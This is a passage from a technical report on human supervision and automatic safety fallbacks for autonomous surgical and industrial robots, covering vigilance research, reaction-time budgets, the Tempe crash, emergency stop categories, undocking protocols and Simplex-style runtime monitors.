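The water company's operator can change her mind about a slowly closing valve only if she is watching when the pressure becomes abnormal. The rules described so far require a qualified person at the controls or the screen, but none sets a standard for what share of faults that person must catch. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how reliably people notice faults, mostly in laboratories and simulators. Very few experiments have involved surgeons, so conclusions about the operating room are largely inferred from other kinds of work.

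### Noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting

Gaube and colleagues set conditions for monitoring and intervention that fit the four steps of a supervisor's task: noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Each condition can fail during bone milling.

| Step | Precondition | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The relevant information is available in time. | Blood hides the edge of the cut. |
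| Notice | The supervisor detects it. | The surgeon is looking at the screen when the burr drifts. |
| Interpret | The supervisor understands what it means. | She takes a registration error for normal vibration. |
| Decide and act | The supervisor has the authority, skill, willingness and awareness to intervene. | She hesitates because stopping would prolong the operation. |
| Act | An intervention is available and suits the situation. | The stop works, but too late to save the ligament. |

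Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until it justifies stepping in. A surgeon who needs little evidence will catch more faults but also interrupt more operations that were going well. Her hospital can influence how much evidence she needs. If it rewards short operating times, each unnecessary stop counts against her more, and she will tend to wait longer.

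Adding a second supervisor doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two people formally assigned to oversight would each leave it to the other. The robot operator and the plant operator at the valve could do the same unless the company specifies which operator must stop the robot for each fault.

### The time budget

Each step takes time, and so does stopping the machine. Supervision can prevent harm only if

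t(notice and interpret) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) < T

where T is the time budget, measured here up to the moment when the tool would reach the tissue.

Suppose the first sign of a fault is an instrument moving at 5 millimetres per second towards a blood vessel 3 millimetres away. It will reach the vessel in 0.6 seconds. Even the simplest reaction takes the surgeon about 0.2 seconds, and if the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to stop, she has only 0.3 seconds to judge whether the movement is wrong. If that judgement takes one second, the instrument could travel about 6.5 millimetres before it stops, more than twice the distance to the vessel. A surgeon who waits for the movement before reacting will probably be too late.

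Engineers can give the surgeon more time to respond by slowing the robot near delicate tissue. If the whole response takes three seconds, the instrument must cover the last 3 millimetres at less than 1 millimetre per second. If the robot doesn't slow down, the surgeon has to recognise the error while the instrument is still more than 15 millimetres away. The robot could also display its intended path before it moves, so the surgeon can see whether the target is wrong.

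Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, measured takeover times for a simulated car controlled from a da Vinci console. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, and the drivers had to take control. In half of the scenarios the alarm was false because the pedestrian was on the pavement.

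The participants took 2.7 seconds on average to make their first control input in runs without a collision, and 2.82 seconds in runs with one. Most of the three-second warning had therefore passed before they began to steer or brake.

Takeover time did not predict collisions. Awareness, which the researchers measured with questions after each run, was a better predictor, but only in the last two scenarios. These results suggest that a supervisor can take the controls quickly and still do the wrong thing. Participants' awareness improved over the four scenarios, but their takeover time did not. The sample is small, and everyone seems to have met the scenarios in the same order, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from differences in difficulty.

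A surgeon who is already watching the tissue should respond faster than someone typing on a phone, but takeover times vary widely, so a hospital also has to plan for slow responses. Levendovics and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over a car in non-urgent situations. *Take over!*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, compared warnings of five and seven seconds in a driving simulator. Drivers with the shorter warning decided faster but generally handled the situation worse. A fast reaction under pressure is therefore poor evidence that the warning was long enough.

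### Attention during a long watch

The British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a clock whose pointer moved in small steps and occasionally made a double step, which volunteers had to report. They missed roughly one in six double steps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for two hours without making mistakes.

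Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on it. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, participants watched a similar clock while responding to occasional flashes of light. As time passed, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both problems. Slower reactions matter when people supervise robots because they use up more of the time budget.

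Researchers disagree about what causes the decline in vigilance. People may become worse at telling a real signal from a harmless one, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure about. They may also look away or think about something else. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of all three in a 20-minute task.

The remedy for poor supervision depends on its cause. A clear rule for when to stop the robot may help a supervisor who has become reluctant to act, but one who has stopped looking needs a break or something to do. Rare faults make reluctance more likely. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 2% to 36% of displays contained a target. Observers became somewhat more reluctant to report targets over time, especially when targets were rare. A robot fit for surgery should have dangerous faults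 in far fewer than 2% of its movements.

None of this shows how many minutes a surgeon can safely watch a robot. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes research linking when attention declines, and by how much, to the demands of the task. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* adds individual differences in stress, motivation and mind wandering. An operating surgeon has a more varied picture to watch than a clock face, and far more reason to care about it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, point out that studies of partly automated cars also disagree about how much mental work supervision involves. A surgeon can probably stay alert through the half-minute of autonomous movement in the longest rabbit operation, but a utility should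 be much less confident that an employee can stay alert while watching drone footage for a whole shift.

### When the robot rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, observed that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, including emergencies. Operators have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal running, but they get less practice because the machine does the routine work. If the designers chose the machine because it decides faster or better than operators do, the operators also cannot check each of its decisions as it makes them.

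People also have less reason to watch a reliable machine. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and occurs in experts as well as novices. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Suppose a surgical robot makes a dangerous error in one operation out of 1,000. A surgeon who supervises 200 operations a year will encounter such an error about once every five years, so she can hardly tell from her own experience whether she must watch the robot closely or can safely ignore it. A related problem is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a surgeon might see the burr close to a ligament but trust the screen, which shows it inside the planned boundary.

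*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to measure how the degree of automation affects people. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation not only analysed information but also selected actions.

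The size of this effect among experienced professionals is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They also doubt that laboratory results can predict performance in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator experiment was not a proper test. If the extra automation made no difference in normal operation, the experiment could not show whether automation that does help also makes people perform worse when it fails.

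Both criticisms are partly right. Few of the 18 experiments involved real operators in complex workplaces, but one null result from a simulator is weak evidence that experts are immune. A hospital should expect some loss of performance when a surgeon takes over from a robot, but should not assume the loss will be as large as in the laboratory.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber had placed an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

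| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down. |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg, but the software does not correctly predict her path. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an emergency and begins a programmed one-second delay before any braking. |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert. |

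Uber had programmed the delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her until it ended. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had also weakened the other protections. It had reduced the crew from two people per car to one and disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A camera recorded the operator's face, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

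Uber had assigned a supervisor, but the car was not under continuous supervision. An inspector who checked only whether a trained person was at the controls would have found nothing wrong.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Employers could save more on labour if each supervisor watched several robots. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate the maximum number in 2003:

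N = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back on track. If each inspection robot in a substation can work for nine minutes before it needs three minutes of help, one operator can handle 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 robots. The "+1" is the robot she is helping while the other three work on their own.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots take turns needing help. In the example, each needs help a quarter of the time. If they need help at random, the chance that at least one of the other three needs the operator at any given moment is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Mary Cummings and colleagues later lowered the estimated number of robots by adding waiting time to the formula, including the time the operator takes to notice a problem and work out what has happened.

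Simultaneous failures are a bigger problem. If a storm or a faulty software update stops all four robots, the last one waits nine minutes for help. An inspection robot halted on the ground can usually wait that long, but a robot holding a live wire may not be able to. A company should therefore calculate the longest time a robot could wait for its operator and compare it with each robot's time budget.

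Continuous supervision allows no neglect time, so the formula gives 0 ÷ IT + 1 = 1, or one robot per person. A surgeon could alternate between two operating rooms if the robot she left stayed in a safe state until she returned, but she would still supervise only one moving robot at a time. Some functions need more than one supervisor per robot, such as when a plant operator and a robot operator both watch a valve turn.

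By the same reasoning, one licensed operator in charge of a fleet of microreactors could respond to alarms and check each reactor regularly, but could not continuously supervise them all.

### Can required oversight make people less safe?

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that requiring human oversight can create false assurance, because people often cannot perform the oversight required. This false assurance makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

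Green wrote about software that helps officials make decisions, such as by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An official may never find out that a score was wrong, whereas a surgeon usually sees a cut vessel bleed. A robot's errors are often easier to detect than those of such software, but the supervisor has far less time to correct them.

Research on people working with AI gives Green some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. These were mostly decision tasks, not emergencies with a moving robot, but the results still make it hard to assume that adding a person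 always improves safety.

Human presence also affects trust, whether or not the person can prevent harm. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, oversee decisions and intervene if necessary, even if a robot performed the surgical actions. If the surgeon has 0.6 seconds to respond, her presence may reassure patients about an error that she could not stop.

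The supervisor may then take the blame. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes a survey with more than 10,900 responses about harm from a fully autonomous surgical robot. Respondents assigned some blame to the surgeon even when she had played no part in the decision. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

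But the argument does not justify removing the supervisor, because people can protect patients and infrastructure when they have enough time and information. In the fourth rabbit operation, the surgeon finished by hand after the robot stopped. In the 2003 blackout, operators would have had about an hour to prevent the cascade if their alarm had worked.

Green recommends that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that people can perform the oversight. Manheim and Homewood similarly demand an argument about each specific risk. A hospital could apply Green's recommendation by listing the faults the surgeon is supposed to catch and how long she would have to stop each one. If she would have too little time to stop a fault, the hospital would need another protection against it, whether or not the law requires her to be in the room.

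*Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), goes further than Green in claiming that avoiding immediate human control may be safer when a device has to act very fast or very accurately. Its example is an eye surgery robot whose user may know too little about the robot's state to intervene well. The chapter reports no data to support this claim.

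A person cannot correct an error within a few hundredths of a second, and a mistaken intervention can itself cause damage. Some of the drivers at the da Vinci console had collisions even when the alarm was false. In laser eye surgery, an automatic tracker already follows small eye movements faster than a surgeon could, but in many systems the laser fires only while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal. Her employer can leave the fast corrections to the machine and still let her stop the treatment.

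The machine also needs limits that cover every situation it will meet. Manheim and Homewood say that control without human oversight requires engineers to define all the relevant systems and scenarios in advance, as they do for fuel injection in a car. Engineers can do this for a laser that follows a planned pattern on an eye docked to the machine, but it is much harder in the abdomen, where anatomy varies and tissue moves. The RAPS chapter's claim is therefore plausible for short, tightly specified actions but poorly supported for whole operations. Even for eye surgery, the chapter calls for continuous oversight and periodic review of past results.

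### Making supervision work better

One remedy is to give the supervisor part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a simulated combat task in which the computer either did everything or found the target and left the decision to fire to the person. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept that decision. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* similarly found that people recovered less well from a failure when automation had been carrying out the task. But in the same experiment, performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

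Physical contact with the controls may also keep a supervisor involved. In *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, Papenmeier had students supervise a robot that moved rings, a common exercise in surgical training. They noticed failures faster when they held the input device and felt it move with the robot than when they only watched. They did not finish the task faster or more accurately after taking over, and holding the device required more effort. Holding the device also increased their trust in the system, which could be a disadvantage if supervisors stopped checking it over months of use. Surgeons might respond differently, since the participants were new to the system and the task.

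The research on breaks supports rotating supervisors. A utility can change the person watching a drone feed every 20 or 30 minutes, and schedule the change while the drone is returning to its base or holding still. The new supervisor needs time to learn what has happened, so changing people during a delicate action would add a new risk. Hospitals can't rotate supervisors as easily because they would need a second surgeon who knew the patient and the plan.

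Alerts can reduce the need to spot faint signs by eye. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes a system that warns a surgeon when an instrument breaks a safety limit specific to the current step of the task. The results were encouraging but came from a small number of trials in which non-experts removed simulated damaged tissue in a dry laboratory. How to convey the warnings safely to a surgical team is still an open question.

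False alarms can make an alarm system less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a system detects 99% of dangerous errors and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal operations. If one operation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the team will hear about ten false alarms for every real one and may learn to ignore them all. An alert should therefore identify the problem and come early enough for the surgeon to check it.

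Showing people more about what the automation is doing can also help, but less reliably as the automation does more. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this information improved performance when the automation controlled individual plant components. A third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, which an autonomous surgical robot resembles more closely.

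Approval at planned pauses avoids some of the vigilance problem. The surgeon who checks the clips before SRT-H cuts the duct does not have to notice a brief event while the robot is moving. The robot waits as long as she needs, so her reaction time does not matter. This works only if the pause comes before the irreversible step and she can see enough to judge it. It does not help if the instrument slips between pauses, and after several hundred correct clips she may approve the next set without looking carefully. Requiring her to identify the duct and the artery on the screen would take more effort than pressing "approve", but would make automatic approval less likely.

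Training on rare faults can give supervisors experience that they do not get in normal operation. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect, then tell staff whether they found the threat. A utility could similarly add pictures of cracked insulators to its drone footage. A hospital cannot create real faults during an operation, so its surgeons would have to practise in a simulator. Participants in the driving experiment understood the situation better with repetition, which is a modest reason to expect training to help. Their takeover time did not improve, however, so training should not be a reason to shorten the time budget.

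Supervisors also need to keep practising the work that the robot has taken over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and the AI only pointed out polyps rather than performing the procedure. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, recommends that training programmes preserve basic operating skills. A hospital with autonomous robots could reserve some suitable operations for surgeons to perform by hand, even if the robot would be quicker.

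## Emergency stops, safe states and automatic fallback

A supervisor who intervenes usually stops the robot first. The outcome depends on how the stop cuts power to the motors, what the robot is holding, and who or what takes over. Some faults develop too fast for a person to stop the robot in time, so engineers also give robots limits and backup controllers that act automatically.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

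IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how they work on a robot arm. The last two columns of the table follow from the standard's definitions.

| Category | Power to the motors | Arm holding tissue | Arm carrying a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | The tip may jerk sideways and pull on the tissue. | The load may swing, or drop if the arm or gripper has no brake. |
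| 1 | On until the arm has stopped, then off | The arm slows smoothly, but travels a little further first. | The arm sets its own pace of braking, then the brakes hold the load. |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors hold the instrument still and can move it again at once. | The motors carry the weight for as long as the power lasts. |

According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, part of a robot manual, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path. A deviation of a few millimetres could tear a bile duct, though it would hardly matter in a warehouse. The advantage of category 0 is that it works even when the control software has failed.

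A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but needs working software to do so. According to the same manual, the power goes off after one second or once the robot stands still. An instrument that slowed steadily from 5 millimetres per second over the full second would travel another 2.5 millimetres, most of the 3 millimetres to the blood vessel in the earlier example.

Category 2, which leaves the power on, suits a short pause. Similarly, the da Vinci's instruments hold their position when the surgeon lifts her head from the viewer. But an arm that still has power can move again if its software is faulty, so IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The installer can choose between those two under a manufacturer's safety manual, ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*.

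Stopping the arm does not necessarily stop the tool. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns of hazards while a machine coasts to a halt after losing power, and a burr without a brake would coast in the same way. The IEC (2019) standard for surgical robots defines a "protective stop" that halts motion but leaves the control system able to resume. A person or the software can trigger it, and the manufacturer can make it also switch off the instrument's energy. Without that cutoff, the arm could freeze with the cutting current on and burn whatever the instrument was touching. IEC (2026) has since issued a draft revision.

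OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, notes in its technical manual that electric robots stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones. If a hydraulic line bursts, the loss of pressure can drop the arm on a worker. When the initial risk is medium or higher, OSHA also advises against relying mainly on complementary protective measures, which include the emergency stop button under machine-safety standards. The advice concerns factory workers, but it applies at least as well to an anaesthetised patient, who cannot move out of the way.

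### What counts as safe depends on the task

Staying still is unsafe for some robot functions, though engineers often treat it as the safe state because it is easy to achieve and check.

| Function | Danger if it freezes or loses power | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Milling bone | A burr that is still turning keeps cutting or heats the bone. | Stop the burr, hold the arm still, and let the surgeon withdraw it. |
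| Holding the liver aside | The liver moves with each breath and pulls against the jaws. | Limit the force and let the arm give way slightly. |
| Pinching a bleeding vessel | Bleeding restarts if the jaws open. | Keep the jaws closed until something else controls the bleeding. |
| Inspecting a line by drone | The drone falls. | Hover, return or land, depending on battery and surroundings. |
| Pumping reactor coolant | The fuel overheats. | Keep pumping, from another power supply if necessary. |

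The same gripper appears twice in the table with opposite requirements, so its designer cannot use the same response for every fault. The software would have to track what the gripper is doing, or the surgeon would have to enter that information.

A safe state can also be safe for only a limited time. Suppose a drone can no longer detect its landing place, has six minutes of battery left and needs four minutes to fly home. It can hover for less than two minutes while its operator decides what to do, because it also needs a reserve for wind. After that, it has to land nearby, which may mean on a road or a live conductor. A utility should therefore choose emergency landing sites before the flight.

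The emergency stop worked at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, but the plant could not maintain a safe state. The three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel still needed cooling because reactor fuel gives off about 6% of full thermal power immediately after shutdown. The tsunami then disabled the power supplies for cooling, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

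### Releasing the robot and operating by hand

The last fallback in robotic surgery is to finish the operation without the robot. Surgeons call this conversion, and it may mean switching to hand-held instruments or opening the patient's abdomen or chest. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) cites a conversion rate of about 1%. Nobody has established how often teams have to undock the robot (detach it from the patient) in an emergency.

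Ryan and colleagues asked 52 people who work with surgical robots, mostly surgeons and first assistants, to vote on what a team should do. They distinguish two situations. In a controlled undocking, the team has time to follow a sequence:

1. The surgeon declares the emergency, stops operating, and says which arm, if any, is controlling bleeding.
2. The team repeats aloud which arm nobody may touch.
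3. The team straightens the other instruments, releases them from the tissue and takes them out before detaching their arms.
4. The arm that controls the bleeding stays until a hand-held instrument or a surgeon's hand has taken over.
5. Staff move the robot's cart away once all the arms are free.

An uncontrolled undocking takes place when the patient's heart has stopped or the surgeon cannot control the bleeding with the robot. The surgeon orders the team to remove all the instruments immediately, and a suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has left the console and scrubbed in.

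The fourth step took three rounds of voting. The first version called for inserting an extra port for a hand-held instrument, and only two-thirds agreed. Several panellists objected that teams usually keep the robot's arm in place until they have opened the abdomen. All 40 who voted on the final version accepted it, but their agreement doesn't show that the step is fast or safe, and nobody has tested the protocol. The panel voted only on the individual steps, and the researchers set the order themselves. The panel also included no scrub or circulating nurses, although the protocol has circulating staff move the cart.

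The order of steps matters because teams make mistakes with it. In a study by Zattoni and colleagues, summarised in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, poor sequencing contributed to 70% of the errors when a team practised emergency conversion 20 times. With practice, the team cut the time it needed by 55.2%.

Some steps need tools that staff rarely use. *Standardising robotic system setup* describes a hexagonal key for opening an instrument's jaws by hand and a lever that lets staff move the cart during a power failure. An interlock stops the cart from driving away while any arm is attached to a port. This prevents the robot from dragging on the patient, but one overlooked arm can delay the evacuation. According to *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team*, 7 of 25 theatre staff in a Brazilian university hospital had encountered emergency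 undocking, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems.

*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) reports the response times in 18 simulated cardiac arrests, run in three rounds of six teams each. The last round was unannounced and took place three to five months later, with the staff regrouped into different teams. The average time to start chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 46.8 and then 31.8 seconds. One untrained team took 106 seconds. Two earlier studies the paper cites found similar gains from training, from 101 to 48 seconds and from 71 to 25.

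Teams took 20.8 seconds on average to detach a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds to detach a Hugo, whose arms stand on separate carts. Chest compressions still began at about the same time with both robots, because in five of the nine Hugo simulations somebody started them after the instruments were out but while the last arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues hesitate to recommend this shortcut, since a team in a hurry could start compressions with an instrument still inside the patient.

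These times are probably optimistic for a real patient. The same staff had taken 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes for a Hugo after routine operations, though they had no reason to hurry. The simulation also left out bleeding, which would require the team to keep one arm in place while opening the abdomen. Ryan and colleagues give an average of 180 seconds from declaring the emergency to reaching the patient, but this is an assumption for planning a trial of their protocol. A hospital that relies on conversion as its fallback should therefore expect it to take minutes, and needs other protection against injuries that become irreversible sooner.

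### Limits that act without a person

The simplest automatic protection is a fixed limit on force, speed or position. A force limit stops or relaxes the arm when it pushes or pulls too hard. It works well for a grasper but poorly for a blade, which can cut an artery with very little force. The sensor also registers force only after the blade has touched the tissue. A speed limit gives every other protection more time to act, but it does not prevent contact either.

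Workspace limits keep the arm out of places where it could do harm. OSHA's manual describes limiting devices that stop all motion independently of the robot's program, so an error in the program cannot disable them. The permitted space must include the distance the robot travels after the device triggers. If an arm needs 30 millimetres to stop, the device must trigger at least 30 millimetres before a wall.

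Surgeons need boundaries that match the shape of the patient's anatomy. In the knee operation, trackers on the leg keep the boundary aligned with the planned cut, and the controller checks the tool's position against the boundary many times a second. Depending on the robot, the controller slows the tool, pushes back against the surgeon's hand or switches the tool off at the edge.

This works for bone because bone keeps its shape and the trackers move with it. If a tracker slips, the boundary moves to the wrong place without any outward sign. The abdomen has nothing rigid to attach a tracker to, so software would have to find the bile duct again in each camera image. The boundary would be only as reliable as that recognition.

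### The Simplex design

Fixed limits define where a robot may not go, but not what it should do when it gets close. The Simplex design provides a second controller for that situation. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to Lui Sha in 2001, and engineers have used it in flight control and spacecraft.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a control system with three parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, performs the task but has no safety guarantee. A simple controller does less, often only stopping the machine, but engineers can verify it. A runtime monitor selects which controller is active.

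The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for that controller to keep the robot inside the safe region. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable states in advance, meaning all the combinations of position and speed from which the simple controller can do this. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the robot could leave this set before the next check. If so, it switches immediately.

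For an instrument moving straight towards a blood vessel, where the simple controller only brakes, the rule is to switch when

d ≤ v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + e

Here d is the measured distance to the vessel, v the speed towards it, t the delay before braking begins (including the wait for the next check), a the braking rate, and e the largest expected error in the measured distance. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the distance covered while braking. The formula relies on a separate limit that prevents the complex controller from increasing v during the delay.

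Take a delay of 0.05 seconds, a braking rate of 100 millimetres per second squared and a possible error of 1 millimetre.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/s | 0.25 mm | 0.125 mm | 1 mm | about 1.4 mm |
| 20 mm/s | 1 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm | 4 mm |
| 40 mm/s | 2 mm | 8 mm | 1 mm | 11 mm |

At 20 millimetres per second, the instrument stops a quarter of a second after the monitor triggers the switch, about the time a person needs for the simplest reaction. Doubling the speed nearly triples the switching distance, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

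Recoverable states are harder to find for real machines, which rarely move in a straight line towards one obstacle. Nesti and colleagues describe several methods for finding them. For a simple machine, engineers can prove mathematically that the simple controller will bring it back to balance from any state within a certain region. They can also compute every state the machine might reach next, but this may take too much computing power to do in real time. When the equations are too uncertain for either method, engineers set an envelope of maximum speeds and minimum distances. Nesti and colleagues used the first method for an inverted pendulum and an envelope for a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the neural network in both. Because a rover can stop and wait, its test provides little evidence about machines for which stopping is dangerous.

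### When the robot is wrong about what it sees

Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because it does not require anyone to verify the neural network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), design and testing cannot guarantee that such a system will meet only situations its engineers foresaw. The monitor can help in some unforeseen situations because it reacts to where the instrument is going, whatever the cause.

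The guarantee holds only if the monitor's measurements are correct to within the allowed error. Suppose the vision software places the vessel 5 millimetres further away than it is, perhaps because blood covers its edge. At 20 millimetres per second, the monitor switches when it measures a distance of 4 millimetres. By then the instrument is already 1 millimetre inside the vessel and needs up to 3 more to stop, even though the monitor and brakes have worked as designed.

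*ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a knee surgery robot that checks commands against set rules. Its model, trained on 21 knee operations, turns scans, camera pictures, tracking data and a written instruction into commands to move, align and cut. A filter blocks commands that break the rules, so the model cannot order a cut before a valid alignment. These checks do not guarantee success, and the robot's success rate averaged 86% in seven trials on an artificial knee.

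The filter makes the commands well-formed and physically possible, but failures still occurred. If the tracking is wrong, the robot can align perfectly with the wrong plane and then receive permission to cut there. The success measure is also lenient for a question of safety, because Lu and colleagues averaged the deviation over six cuts, so five good cuts could mask a bad one.

A better approach is to make the limits depend on how well the robot can see. Wang and colleagues propose that when smoke or blood hides the vessels, their endoscopic assistant should keep estimating where they are, give more weight to preoperative scans, and restrict its own movements as uncertainty grows. In the formula, this means increasing e, the possible error. If e rises from 1 to 5 millimetres, the switching distance at 20 millimetres per second rises from 4 to 8 millimetres. But the robot has to detect that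 its view has become unreliable, and a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Wang and colleagues say that such models still need work to respond in under a second, and that making them smaller and faster may make their reasoning less reliable. The monitor therefore has to run separately from the model, without waiting for it to finish.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), like its predecessor Perception Simplex, applies the design to what a vehicle or robot detects, not just to its control commands. In surgery, a force sensor or an ultrasound probe could provide a second indication of where a blood vessel lies. A second sensor adds less protection if it fails under the same conditions as the first.

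Even with perfect perception, no simple controller can return the patient to a safe state once the scissors have closed on the bile duct, so an emergency stop has to come before the cut. A monitor that checks only distance and speed would also let a robot cut the wrong duct if nobody had marked that duct as forbidden. The surgeon's approval before the cut protects against that error.

### False alarms and bad handovers

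A cautious monitor can also stop a robot that is moving correctly. In the example, a robot moving at 40 millimetres per second could never work within 11 millimetres of a vessel. The duct and artery of the gallbladder often lie closer together than that, so the monitor would stop the robot before it could place a clip. Slowing the robot to 5 millimetres per second reduces the distance to about 1.4 millimetres and makes the task possible, but the operation takes longer.

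*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same trade-off for mobile robots. If engineers can prove that the robot can recover from only a small region of states, the monitor has to intervene at the edge of that region, even though many states beyond it are safe. Jäger and colleagues use several simple controllers and choose among them according to the situation, which gives the complex controller more room to operate. In tests, the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

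A monitor can also switch back and forth. It stops the robot at 4 millimetres, the instrument backs off slightly, the complex controller resumes and moves forward, and the monitor stops it again. An instrument that did this while holding tissue would tug on it repeatedly. The usual remedy is to set a larger distance for resuming than for stopping, such as 6 millimetres. In surgery, it may be better to require the surgeon's consent before the robot resumes.

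Removing a protection to avoid false alarms can be worse than the false alarms themselves. The one-second braking delay in Uber's test car used up most of the time left before the crash in Tempe.

A fallback that simply hands the problem to a person can be dangerous, because it may do so when the task is hardest. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed, because the readings no longer agreed. The pilots, who had been monitoring a routine cruise, had to fly by hand without a reliable airspeed. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

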